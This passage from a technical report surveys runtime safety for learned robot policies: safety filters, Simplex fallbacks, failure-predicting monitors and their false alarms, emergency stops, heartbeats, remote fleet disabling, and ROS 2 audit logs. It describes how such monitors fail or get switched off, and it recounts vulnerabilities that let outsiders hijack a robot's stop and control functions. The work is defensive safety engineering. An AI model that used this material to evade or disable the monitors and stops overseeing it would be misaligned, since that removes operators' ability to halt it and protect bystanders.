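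The physical trials used an SO-101, a small tabletop arm, on four tasks, with four attempts per task with the filter and four without. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without. The drop in contacts is unlikely to be due to chance, but somebody moved the obstacle by hand, so the two sets of attempts were not identical.

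VLPSA protects the whole arm and any object it is holding. In simulation it raised the share of attempts without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent, or to 76.7 per cent when it didn't protect the held object. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran it on a physical Franka arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. In the continuous trial they describe, the arm completed two tasks and h stayed positive throughout. The trial shows that the filter can keep up with a real scene, but one trial can't establish a collision rate. The system used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, far more sensing than many robots carry.

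### What happens to the policy when a filter intervenes

A filter can prevent a collision and still leave the policy stuck. Hu and colleagues noticed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm to heights rarely seen in the policy's training data, where the policy behaved erratically and could not resume its task. In one group of VLPSA's simulated tasks, the success rate fell from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent, although the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision nearly doubled.

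One remedy is to brake along the path the policy has already chosen, so that the robot stays in familiar positions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that this fails when something blocks the path and the robot has to go around it. It proposes training the policy on demonstrations that reach the same goal by different routes. This makes the policy work better with a filter but requires retraining, whereas AEGIS and VLPSA work with an unmodified policy.

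Sometimes no command satisfies every condition, for example when obstacles close in from two sides. Agarwal's program then runs the policy's original command and logs the event. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but in a product it would turn off the protection when the robot has the least room. A filter therefore needs a fallback for these cases.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex design is built around such a fallback. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The automatic recovery that saved the F-16 pilot over Arizona works in much the same way. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test complicated new controllers on dangerous machines and to update control software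 while it was running.

On each cycle, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still bring the robot to safety if it took over at the next cycle. If it could, the monitor passes the policy's command unchanged; otherwise, the fallback takes over now. Or's warehouse robot needs 0.95 metres to stop safely from 1.2 metres per second. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the robot travels up to 12 centimetres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the fallback when the free distance falls to 1.07 metres. Until then the policy drives at full speed, whereas a barrier filter with the settings used above would already have slowed the robot to 0.67 metres per second.

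A safety monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If the policy regains control as soon as the robot is safe again, it may repeat the same mistake, and the robot will alternate between the two controllers. A common precaution is to require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. A filter has to solve an optimisation problem while the robot runs, and it can cause chattering, in which the command flips rapidly back and forth. Simplex avoids the optimisation, but it can leave the policy in control only in states from which engineers have proved that the fallback can recover. If they can prove this for only a few states, the fallback will often interrupt harmless behaviour.

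Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by preparing several fallback controllers and choosing among them according to the situation. They tested the design on a path-following robot, first in two kinds of simulation and then on physical hardware. The robot stayed safe both when they deliberately introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving. Following a path is much simpler than handling objects, though. Braking is often enough for a wheeled robot, but a verified fallback is harder to write for an arm because it may be holding something, such as a hot pan, that it has to put down safely.

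Simplex also depends on perception, because the monitor must know how much space is free. If the monitor uses the same camera and detector as the policy, both will miss the same obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensors for the monitor and the policy, since running several copies of a learned component does not remove the faults they share.

Some systems look like Simplex but lack the verified controller. One is *AEGIS*, described on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and unrelated to the filter of the same name. It reads the internal state of a small policy and calls in a stronger policy when trouble seems likely. Its developers say it recovers twice as many failing attempts as other ways of allocating the same number of calls. This could make a robot more useful, but the stronger policy is also a learned model without a safety guarantee.

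### Physical limits and judgements about meaning

All three mechanisms check physical quantities such as speed, distance, force and time, so they would miss the inappropriate knife handover that Kim and colleagues describe in the guardrails paper. Slowly handing a knife to a child can satisfy the same limits as handing it to an adult who is cooking. A velocity command does not include information about who is receiving the knife or why.

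Gupta makes a related point about policies that reason in words before they act. Such a policy can move smoothly towards the wrong object, and a monitor that checks only the motion cannot detect the error. To detect it, a monitor would have to compare the action with both the instruction and the scene.

The large models that can make this comparison do so only about once a second, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels about 1.2 metres between comparisons.

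The two kinds of check overlap. A barrier filter that treated every object as an obstacle would stop the robot from picking anything up. AEGIS therefore needs a vision-language model to name the obstacle, and VLPSA removes the target object from its map of occupied space. These judgements can be wrong, and in 6 of 624 simulated attempts, Agarwal's system guarded the wrong object because the model had named it incorrectly.

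A generic layer can check how old a command is, how fast it tells the robot to move and whether it keeps the robot within a fixed workspace, as long as someone has set the limits. Keeping the robot away from obstacles also requires sensors and a model of the robot's body. Deciding which objects the robot may touch, or who may receive them, requires knowledge of the task.

### Predicting failure from the policy's movements

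Another group of monitors looks for signs that the policy is failing at its task. Researchers often evaluate them by AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Gupta compared several warning signs in three policies. VQ-BeT chooses movements from a learned set of discrete codes. Diffusion Policy starts with random noise and refines it into a smooth path. ACT predicts continuous chunks of movement. For this analysis, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy each attempted the same simulated pushing task 100 times, and ACT made 50 attempts to pass a cube between two simulated arms.

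| Warning sign | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements that reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Breaches of the speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Jerk was a good sign of failure for VQ-BeT, which tends to fail with shaky, oscillating movements. It was no better than guessing for Diffusion Policy, whose movements remain smooth when it stalls. A jerk monitor moved from VQ-BeT to Diffusion Policy would still run, but its warnings would be useless. Frequent reversals were a good sign of failure for all three policies, probably because a robot that keeps changing direction is not making progress.

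Gupta calls speed checks the most common safety mechanism in deployment code for these models, and describes their poor scores as a blind spot. They do predict failure poorly, but the purpose of a speed limit is to reduce how hard the robot can hit something, whether or not the task succeeds. In ACT's failures, the movements looked normal but did not accomplish the task, which may be a nuisance rather than a danger.

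The high scores for reversals may come partly from movements after an attempt had already gone wrong, because Gupta calculated each sign over the whole attempt. The results show that the monitor can sort finished attempts, but not that it would have given a warning in time. All the tests were simulated. ACT had a different task from the other two policies, so its scores may partly reflect the task.

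### Predicting failure from inside the model

A monitor can also read the policy's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of OpenVLA. OpenVLA attempted five simulated tasks 20 times each, first with normal camera images and then with a black rectangle covering part of the view. The rectangle cut the success rate from 57 to 17 per cent.

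Within the failed attempts, the best probe scored 0.972 at identifying the steps shortly before the failure. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image from side to side without retraining the probe, the score fell to 0.689. The probe had learned something beyond the black rectangle, but much of its accuracy did not carry over to a different disturbance. Even the higher score is inflated, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed.

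The same probe issued an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt when the images were normal. Mahato and Ren set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from these runs, so roughly one step in twenty scored above it. A higher threshold would produce fewer warnings but miss more failures. OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 attempts with normal images, so some of the warnings may have been justified.

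Tests on physical robots are few and small. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports tests of monitors for π0.5 on two tasks. On a task with a stove, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, and raised a false alarm in 1 of 8 successful attempts. On a task with cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures and again raised one false alarm. It caught all 6 failures on the second cup but none of the 4 on the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any situation that the monitor had learned to recognise.

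*VLA-FAIL* (2026) tested two monitoring signals on real robots, and only the combination was reliable across tasks. One signal worked best when the robot made rapid, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations. The other worked best when the robot kept retrying the same action or fell back on a habitual movement that did not fit the scene. This agrees with Gupta's finding that policies fail in different ways, and suggests that even a single policy may need more than one monitor.

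### False alarms over a working day

A robot that attempts one task a minute makes 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift. At 3.32 warnings per attempt, it would produce about 1,594 warnings, or one every 18 seconds. If an operator took 30 seconds to check each warning, checking them all would take more than 13 hours. Even if nine out of ten warnings were justified, about 159 per shift would be false alarms.

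The monitor on the stove task did much better. It raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts, which would mean about 60 a day at the same pace. With so few attempts, though, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

As a policy improves, a smaller share of the monitor's alarms are real. Suppose a commercial robot makes about 500 attempts a day and fails 2 per cent of them, or about ten. A monitor with the stove task's rates would catch seven of those failures and raise about 59 false alarms. Only one alarm in nine would be real, so operators would have good reason to doubt each one.

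Some developers expect operators to turn off a monitor that raises false alarms. In the ROS forum thread *Exploring Runtime Trust and Authorization Patterns for ROS2-Based Autonomous Systems*, one participant calls this the normal failure mode for software that can block a robot's actions. The participant says that if nobody has measured the false-alarm rate, the operator discovers it during a demonstration and disables the software. Another participant, who discloses having built a related open-source tool, warns that teams bypass security measures that slow them down. These are practitioners' opinions, but the incentives they describe are plausible, because a false stop delays the operator immediately, while the accident that the monitor might prevent is rare.

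The first participant's own gate blocked something in 5 of 100 harmless attempts, or about 24 times a day at one attempt a minute. All five cases came from two of the ten tasks, which showed that the limit was set wrong for those tasks. Changing the limit for those two tasks would be much better than switching off the whole gate.

A monitor's usefulness also depends on what the robot does after an alarm. Slowing down for a second causes little delay, whereas stopping until a person arrives may take minutes. An accurate warning has little value if a cup has already tipped over, and an intervention can spoil an attempt that would have recovered by itself. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that an alarm should count as useful only if acting on it improves the result. Its method returns the robot and the policy to a saved state and measures how much effort it would take to complete the task after each possible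 response.

### What a shared layer could standardise

The argument for hosting monitors in the middleware is that many robots use it, but the test results suggest that the middleware should standardise the connections before the monitors. The first of these connections is the hook, the point at which a command is held until a monitor responds. Every mechanism described here needs a hook, and a common one would let developers replace a monitor without rewriting the policy.

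Some robots need more than a hook at the policy's output. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts the position of an arm's hand, while a separate controller decides how the other joints move. The filter could not prevent occasional collisions of the elbow and upper arm. To protect the whole arm, it would have to model that controller or move to a lower level of the software. A standard would therefore need a second hook close to the joints. That hook may lie inside a closed controller that only the manufacturer can change.

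A common message format would need to specify the units and scaling of commands. Agarwal's policy produces normalised commands, which the program multiplies by a fixed factor before the filter can use them. Without this factor, a generic check could not apply a limit in metres per second. The message should also include the time of the camera image and the position of each action in its chunk, because a freshness check depends on both.

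There are already proposals for parts of this. A review by Or lists five decisions about an action: authorise it, modify it, block it, use a fallback or refer it to someone else. The list is intended for comparing systems, not as a software interface, but a monitor could send its answer in these terms. Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* proposes an "Action Proposal Contract" between the model and the rest of the robot, with authority over safety kept separate. Neither format will help unless policy developers adopt it, and many of them currently send commands to the motors without using ROS.

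The fallback interface would define how a monitor hands over control, how the fallback confirms that it has taken over, and what must be true before the policy resumes. It should also signal to the policy when its command has been changed. Agarwal notes that the policy cannot see the filter's corrections until it starts its next chunk, which makes recovery harder. The fallback still has to be specific to the robot, since a safe response for a delivery cart could make a humanoid fall over.

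Every robot could run the same range and freshness check, with different limits. A barrier filter could share its optimisation code across robots but would have to be set up for each robot's shape and sensors. *X-Safe* (2026) offers some evidence that more of a monitor can be shared. Its safeguard transfers between different robot arms and worked in hardware tests, with a probabilistic guarantee against collisions, but only where the surroundings hardly move.

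Failure predictors are poorly suited to a single shared program. Gupta's results show that a predictor has to match the policy it monitors, and a probe such as Mahato and Ren's has to be trained for a particular model. The activations a probe reads also never pass through the middleware, so the policy's developer would have to compute and publish the warning score.

NVIDIA is trying to supply much more than the connections. It is extending its safety system for cars to robots under the name Halos, and says it has developed more than 22,000 safety monitors for the underlying platform. Agility Robotics is the first company to use parts of Halos in a humanoid, according to Futurum Group's *How NVIDIA is Building a Critical Safety Layer for Physical AI*. Agility built those parts into its own system for detecting people, so the robot's maker still supplies part of the monitor.

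A shared layer could also make false alarms easier to measure. It could run a new monitor during the robot's normal work and record which actions the monitor would have blocked, without blocking them. The operator would then know the daily number of false alarms before letting the monitor block actions, and could correct the monitor's limits for the tasks that cause most of them. The monitor would protect nobody during the trial, so the fixed limits on speed and force would have to stay active.

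## Emergency stops, remote disabling and revoked permissions

People often use "kill switch" for any mechanism that stops a robot once a person or a monitor has decided it must stop. Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches for AI models but leave unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. For robots, the term covers at least four mechanisms, and the answers to these questions differ for each.

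### Four kinds of stop

An emergency stop is a local, hand-operated control, usually a red button. *Stop and Emergency Stop Function*, a guide from the motor and drive maker Kollmorgen, describes it as the fastest possible shutdown of a machine in a dangerous situation, triggered by a single person.

A protective stop happens automatically. In an example from ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, a safety-rated sensor detects a person and sends a signal to a dedicated safety input on the robot's controller. Someone then has to restart the robot deliberately. Universal Robots' *Ignoring Robot Stops* warns that software must never reset a protective stop by itself.

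A remote disable is a command that an operator or manufacturer sends over a network. It can apply to one robot or a whole fleet, and it can either stop the robots or let them finish what they are doing and keep them from starting again.

The fourth mechanism withdraws a program's permission to send commands but leaves the motors powered. For example, an operator could revoke a policy's permission to publish on /cmd_vel and let a conventional planner drive the robot home. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) separates revoking permission from responding to a fault or hazard, because an action can be physically safe and still be unauthorised.

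| Mechanism | Who or what triggers it | What it cuts | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person near the robot | Motor power, at once or after a controlled stop | Still works if the button has its own wiring |
| Protective stop | A safety-rated sensor or controller | Motor power, at once or after a controlled stop | Still works if the sensor is on the robot or wired to it |
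| Remote disable | An operator or manufacturer at a distance | Movement, or the ability to start | The command does not arrive |
| Withdrawn permission | The robot's owner or a supervisor program | One program's commands | A supervisor on the robot can still act, but an owner elsewhere cannot |

### Three ways to stop a motor

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the three stop categories defined in IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard for machinery. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and stays powered.

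Category 0 is the easiest to make reliable, because a simple circuit can cut the power without any software. But the drive then coasts to a stop, according to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, and when outside forces act on the machine, the stopping time depends on its physical properties. If a wheeled robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and friction slows it by only 0.3 metres per second squared, it would roll 3.75 metres, five times as far as if its motors braked at 1.5 metres per second squared. Brakes that engage when the power goes off would avoid this.

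A category 1 stop is usually shorter and smoother than cutting the power immediately, but it needs working motors and a working motion controller until the robot has stopped. To limit this dependence, a safety controller can request the controlled stop, wait for a fixed time and then cut the power, whether or not the robot has stopped.

A category 2 stop suits a pause in normal work. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for shutdown in case of danger. The motors still have power, so a wrong command could move the robot again. Revoking a policy's permissions leaves the robot in much the same condition, so it cannot replace an emergency stop.

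### Robots that fall without power

A legged robot needs its motors to hold its joints in position, so its legs fold when it loses power, whereas a wheeled robot usually stays upright. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, part of the programming guide for the four-legged robot Spot, warns that abruptly turning off motor power makes the robot drop.

A two-legged robot would fall even if its knees locked, because it stays upright only through constant small corrections. As a rough model, treat it as a stiff pole balanced on its feet. If θ₀ is its lean when the corrections stop, its lean after t seconds is approximately

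θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/l)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the height of the robot's centre of mass. With l = 1 metre, a lean of 1 degree grows to about 11 degrees in one second, and the robot hits the floor soon afterwards. Real knees would fold and bring it down sooner.

By the third generation of Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, its only safety-rated protection was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell whenever communication with that controller failed, according to Agility's *Built for the Real World*. Agility solved this by putting a safety controller on the robot and adding a category 1 stop, so that Digit comes to a controlled stop if it loses the connection.

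This solution still depends on the software that keeps the robot balanced. If that software caused the emergency, the robot may fall during the controlled stop, or still be standing when the timer cuts its power. People therefore have to stay far enough away that a falling robot can't hit them, and Agility kept the humanoids it had deployed behind physical barriers. It designed Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, to work without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the new robot watches for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. A seated robot has a shorter distance to fall, so cutting its power is much less dangerous to anyone nearby.

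The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is still writing a safety standard for balancing robots. According to ISO's proposal, the existing standards do not fit because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots leaves out industrial sites. The engineering association IEEE (2025) also found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still.

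The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is at the committee draft stage, and ISO lists consultation on the draft as begun. Work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group. That would put publication around mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not apply to a humanoid serving customers in a shop or working in a home.

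### Stop messages and heartbeats

The simplest way to stop a robot over a network is to send it a stop message. If the message is lost, the robot keeps moving. Resending the message until the robot confirms receipt helps when the network drops an occasional message, but not when the connection is dead.

A heartbeat is a regular message from the operator's device that permits the robot to move. The robot stops when the messages cease, so a crashed program, a flat battery or a broken radio link has the same effect as pressing the stop button. Handheld robot controls have long used a mechanical version of this idea. The US workplace safety regulator OSHA describes a three-position enabling switch that allows motion only while the worker holds it in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, since a frightened person might do either.

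Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes the heartbeat used on Spot. One or more programs register with the robot and must check in within a set time. For each check-in, the program must flip every bit of a number the robot supplied and send back the result, so a frozen program that keeps sending its last message does not count. A program can also request a stop directly, either cutting motor power at once or having Spot try to stop and sit down before the power goes off.

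Developers can weaken or remove this protection. The documented maximum timeout is 65,530 seconds, more than 18 hours, even for the connection that the robot's firmware verifies. Up to version 3.2 of Spot's software, the motors would not start until a developer had set up the service. Since version 3.3, the robot can run without it.

A newer service lets developers schedule how a robot responds to a lost connection. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records an event after 10 seconds, starts returning after 15, cuts motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60. This is sensible for a legged robot that has walked out of radio range, since it may reconnect without falling over, but it is far too slow to protect someone in the robot's path. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot could travel 22.5 metres before turning back, if nothing else stopped it. Developers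 can also remove these rules at any time.

A short timeout causes unnecessary stops. Suppose a robot is sent ten heartbeats a second, or 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, and the network loses 1 per cent of them at random. If the robot stops after missing two in a row, it will stop without cause about 29 times a shift. Waiting for three reduces that to about once every three or four shifts. Real radio losses come in bursts, for example when a robot passes behind metal shelving, so there would probably be more unnecessary stops than this. Operators may respond by lengthening the timeout, just as they turn off monitors that raise too many false alarms.

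### How far the robot travels before it stops

The formula for the warehouse robot's stopping distance also applies here, without the safety margin. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot travels 0.15 metres during each 100 milliseconds of delay. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared takes another 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres, however quickly the stop signal arrives.

| Delay before braking | Distance during the delay | Total stopping distance |
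|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 0.08 m | 0.83 m |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.15 m | 0.90 m |
| 300 milliseconds | 0.45 m | 1.20 m |
| 1 second | 1.50 m | 2.25 m |

A wired circuit could plausibly achieve the first delay. The third is the longest a robot would keep running without a heartbeat signal if the signal was sent ten times a second and the robot stopped after missing three. The last is the delay added by a person who takes a second to notice the danger and press a button, even if the button works instantly. A robot that shares space with people therefore needs an automatic protective stop as well as a button.

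If the delay before braking exceeds half a second, the robot travels farther during the delay than while braking, so shortening the delay helps more than improving the brakes. A remote operator watching video over a mobile network could easily take longer than half a second to notice a problem and send a command.

### When outsiders can reach the stop function

A stop command sent over a network needs the same protection as a command to move. In July 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory on a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. The advisory covers three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app, with severity scores of 8.7, 7.7 and 8.7.

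Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could reach its control system without logging in, watch its cameras, steer it and use its operating commands, including the emergency stop. A second flaw let another person join a session unnoticed while the legitimate operator was still connected. A third let someone on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

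INCIBE recorded no exploitation of the flaws and reported no solution. Modern Robotics & A.I. still listed them as unfixed on 4 December 2026. An earlier version of the product had a similar weakness. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-41110* (2025) describes that version as running ROS 2 without authentication by default.

The advisory shows two ways a networked stop can fail. An outsider could stop the robot when it should keep moving, and an operator who had lost the connection could not stop it from the app. A heartbeat from the operator's device would help with the second problem, but only if the robot could distinguish that device from an intruder's. A button wired to the motors' power supply would avoid both network problems, but someone would have to get close enough to a moving robot to press it.

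Starting and stopping a robot also call for different rules. In OSHA's guidance, "single point of control" means that only one source can start the robot's motion and no other source can override it. Stopping is safer when several people can do it, including anyone standing beside the robot. The exposed commands on the Vision 60 included one to resume operation, which is more dangerous for an unauthorized person to use than a command to pause.

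### The case for and against remote disabling

Robots that run the same learned policy share its mistakes, so an accident involving one is a warning about all the others. If a faulty update causes one dangerous event per 10,000 hours of operation, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year will have about eight such events every week. If technicians need a week to visit all the robots, those eight events will probably happen in the meantime. A remote command that reached the whole fleet within an hour would prevent almost all of them. Emergency buttons would help only when somebody was close enough and quick enough to press one.

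A fleet owner can often withdraw one function without stopping the robots. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Nearly 3,800 of its vehicles had already been recalled in June, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (Slashdot, 2026). During the freeway pause, Waymo's cars could still use city streets. Such a restriction only requires the company to stop planning freeway routes, so no car has to halt in traffic.

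Stopping in traffic can be dangerous. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November and caused traffic jams. One blocked the intersection of Oak and Cole Streets, although Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, 2026). Flooding stopped these cars, but a remote command to stop on the spot could leave a whole fleet in similar positions. A hospital robot might block a corridor, and a household robot might stop while holding a hot pan.

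Someone could also abuse the command channel. A researcher found that the cloud permissions for Shark's robot vacuums were so broad that one vacuum's credentials could command others in the same cloud region, and he demonstrated this on two of his own. In 24 hours, he also saw replies linked to the command feature for about 674,000 serial numbers in one region, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. This does not mean that anyone took over those vacuums, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja fixed it in its cloud service in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything. Central control exposed many machines at once, but it also made the repair much faster than the updates that robots usually need.

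Accidents could have similar effects. An operator might select the wrong group of robots, or a fault in the disabling service might stop every robot in the fleet. A robot could require signed approval from two people before it obeyed a fleet-wide command, and the owner could try the command on a few robots first. Both precautions take time, so they are better suited to recalling a faulty policy than to responding to an immediate danger.

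The owner must also decide what a robot does when it cannot reach the disabling service. If it keeps running, a faulty policy stays in use on every offline robot, but if it stops at once, every network failure halts it. A reasonable compromise is a temporary permission, which might let the robot run a policy for one hour and be renewed every 20 minutes. The robot would keep working through a short outage, and one that lost contact for longer would stop running the faulty policy within an hour. The robot has to check the expiry time itself, or the permission could remain in effect after it was withdrawn, as happened in SROS2.

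Remote disabling is worth having for a large fleet, as long as its powers are limited. The most useful command would let a robot finish its current job but not start another. A stronger command would tell the robot to go to a safe place and stop. Each robot would work out how to comply, because a distant operator may not know that it is on a staircase or in the middle of a road. Only controls on or near the robot should be able to cut its power immediately or restart it after an emergency, because someone needs to check that the area is clear before it restarts.

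### What belongs in software and what needs its own circuit

Shared middleware is a good place to withdraw a policy's permission. A gate in front of /cmd_vel can reject the policy's messages and pass those of a fallback controller while the motors stay powered. Like any monitor, the gate needs its own process and user account. The middleware can also carry remote disable commands, along with their signatures, expiry times and sender records.

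Middleware can send heartbeats, but a component close to the motors should check for them. If the middleware both sends and checks them, one crash could disable both. A motor controller with its own clock can detect that heartbeats have stopped and begin a controlled stop even after the main computer has failed.

The emergency stop and the automatic protective stop need to work without ROS 2 or the main computer. On a wheeled robot, a button or safety-rated sensor can trigger a circuit that cuts motor power. Husarion, a maker of mobile robots, provides a separate emergency unit. Switches on a circuit board determine whether the unit stops the robot's movement, cuts power to the user's device or turns off the whole robot. Husarion calls the unit indispensable during development, when software may be unstable, and tells users to test every configuration.

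A separate path for safety signals can share wires with other traffic. Digit sends its safety signals using the FailSafe over EtherCAT protocol, which runs on an ordinary industrial network, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. These include emergency stop signals and sensor feedback, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Such protocols rely on safety-rated devices at both ends, which check each message for errors and go to a safe state if valid messages stop arriving. The network between them can be ordinary equipment because any fault in it leads to a stop. In principle, DDS could carry signals in the same way, but the devices at each end would provide the safety function, and delays in DDS could cause many unnecessary stops.

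To stop safely, a balancing robot needs both a safety controller and a motion controller. The safety controller can start the timer and cut the power, but the motion controller has to make a humanoid sit down. The motion controller should run on separate hardware from the learned policy so that the robot does not fall if the policy's computer crashes.

After a hardware stop, the middleware should discard any movements still waiting to run and make the policy start again from a new image. A policy that produces its actions in chunks may have several movements waiting when the power goes off. If the robot carries them out after a restart, it will be acting on an image of a scene that has since changed, perhaps because someone has stepped in to help. Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing such behaviour by withdrawing authorisation at random points during an action and comparing what the robot does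 with an approved exit plan. The test should also measure how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors, since that delay determines how much farther the robot travels.

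## Audit logs of a robot's commands and decisions

After a robot hurts someone, an investigator has to find out what the robot detected, what the learned policy commanded and whether a monitor or a person intervened. The events may have taken less than a second, so witnesses can't supply most of this. Much of the information already passes through ROS 2 as messages, so the middleware is a convenient place to record it.

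### What an investigator needs

Suppose a delivery robot has hit someone at a loading door. ROS 2 carries only some of the records that the investigator would want.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images and other sensor readings | Whether the robot could have detected the person | ROS topics |
| Model version and settings | Which policy was driving | The developers, if they publish it |
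| Instruction | What someone had told the robot to do | A topic, or a program outside ROS |
| The policy's commands and those sent to the motors | Whether the policy caused the movement | Topics and the motor drive |
| Monitor interventions | Whether a monitor reacted, and when | The monitor, if it reports them |
| Operator actions | Whether a person was steering or pressed stop | The remote control or stop circuit, often outside ROS |

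These records also need a common clock. If the person steps out at 10.0 seconds and the safety controller brakes at 10.2, but the controller's clock is 0.3 seconds behind, its log will show the robot braking at 9.9, before the person appeared.

People who don't trust a robot's owner, such as an insurer or an injured person's lawyer, may need to rely on its audit log. The log therefore has to run whenever the robot can move, cover a fixed list of events, and make any change or deletion detectable. Developers already record a lot for debugging, but they trust their own recordings, so they can save whichever topics interest them and delete the file afterwards.

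### Bag files as evidence

The ROS 2 recording tool, rosbag2, saves timestamped messages in files called bags. According to ROS 2's *Rosbag2* page, the tool's goals are efficient recording and playback. Any node can pause the recorder with a service call, and messages that arrive during the pause are discarded. Another command copies selected parts of a bag into a new one. Both functions help with debugging, but they also make it easy to lose evidence needed in a dispute. SROS2's access rules could restrict which nodes can pause the recorder, but they do not protect a finished bag.

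For each message, a ROS 2 bag stores the content, the topic, the times of sending and receipt, and an optional sequence number. If the sending time is unavailable, rosbag2 uses the receipt time instead, according to ROS 2's *Struct SerializedBagMessage* page. A command that took half a second to arrive would then appear to have arrived instantly. The recorder began using the middleware's own sending and receipt times in April 2024, according to ROS 2's *Changelog for package rosbag2_transport*, so robots on older releases may have less exact timing.

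A message missing from the bag may still have reached the wheels, because the recorder is a subscriber like any other and can miss messages that others receive. Newer versions of rosbag2 can publish a count of lost messages, so an investigator can at least tell that there is a gap.

ROS nodes can also publish diagnostics, which are short status reports marked as normal, warning, error or out of date. A report of an overheating motor or a camera that has stopped sending images could explain a hardware failure. Diagnostics do not normally include the policy's choices.

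### Who sent the command, and who tried to

If two programs publish on /cmd_vel, a bag does not show which of them sent a particular command, because the bag format has no field for the publisher's identifier. Deng and colleagues found in 2022 that ROS 2 messages do not identify their publisher, though the middleware does give the receiving program an identifier for it. Another program may see a different identifier for the same publisher, according to ROS 2's *Struct rmw_message_info_s* page. An identifier that would be unique across programs and machines is still on ROS 2's *Todo List*.

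Developers can work around this by giving the policy, the monitor and the remote control each its own topic, and using access rules to stop any other program from publishing on it. The topic name then identifies the sender.

In June 2020, Canonical added security logging to the Foxy release of ROS 2. Deng and colleagues examined that release, among others, so their statement that SROS2 has no logging features was too broad even at the time. Fazzari (2020) explains in *ROS 2 Foxy Fitzroy and its Enhanced Security Monitoring* that the logging works with two DDS products, Connext and Fast RTPS (now Fast DDS). An operator enables SROS2 and then names a log file in another setting. The log can show that an unauthenticated node tried to join or that a node tried to use a topic without permission.

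The feature is easy to overlook because the ROS 2 documentation's security page for the 2026 release describes only encryption, authentication and access control, although the feature's code still appears in the documentation of later releases. It probably would not have exposed the hostile robots in Deng and colleagues' tests, because the robots' outdated permission files passed every check. It records only security events, so it does not record when a policy with full permission drives a robot too fast.

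### Making changes detectable

A hash chain can show whether someone has altered a log. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, 32 bytes in the case of the common function SHA-256. Changing a single character produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it:

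hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ),

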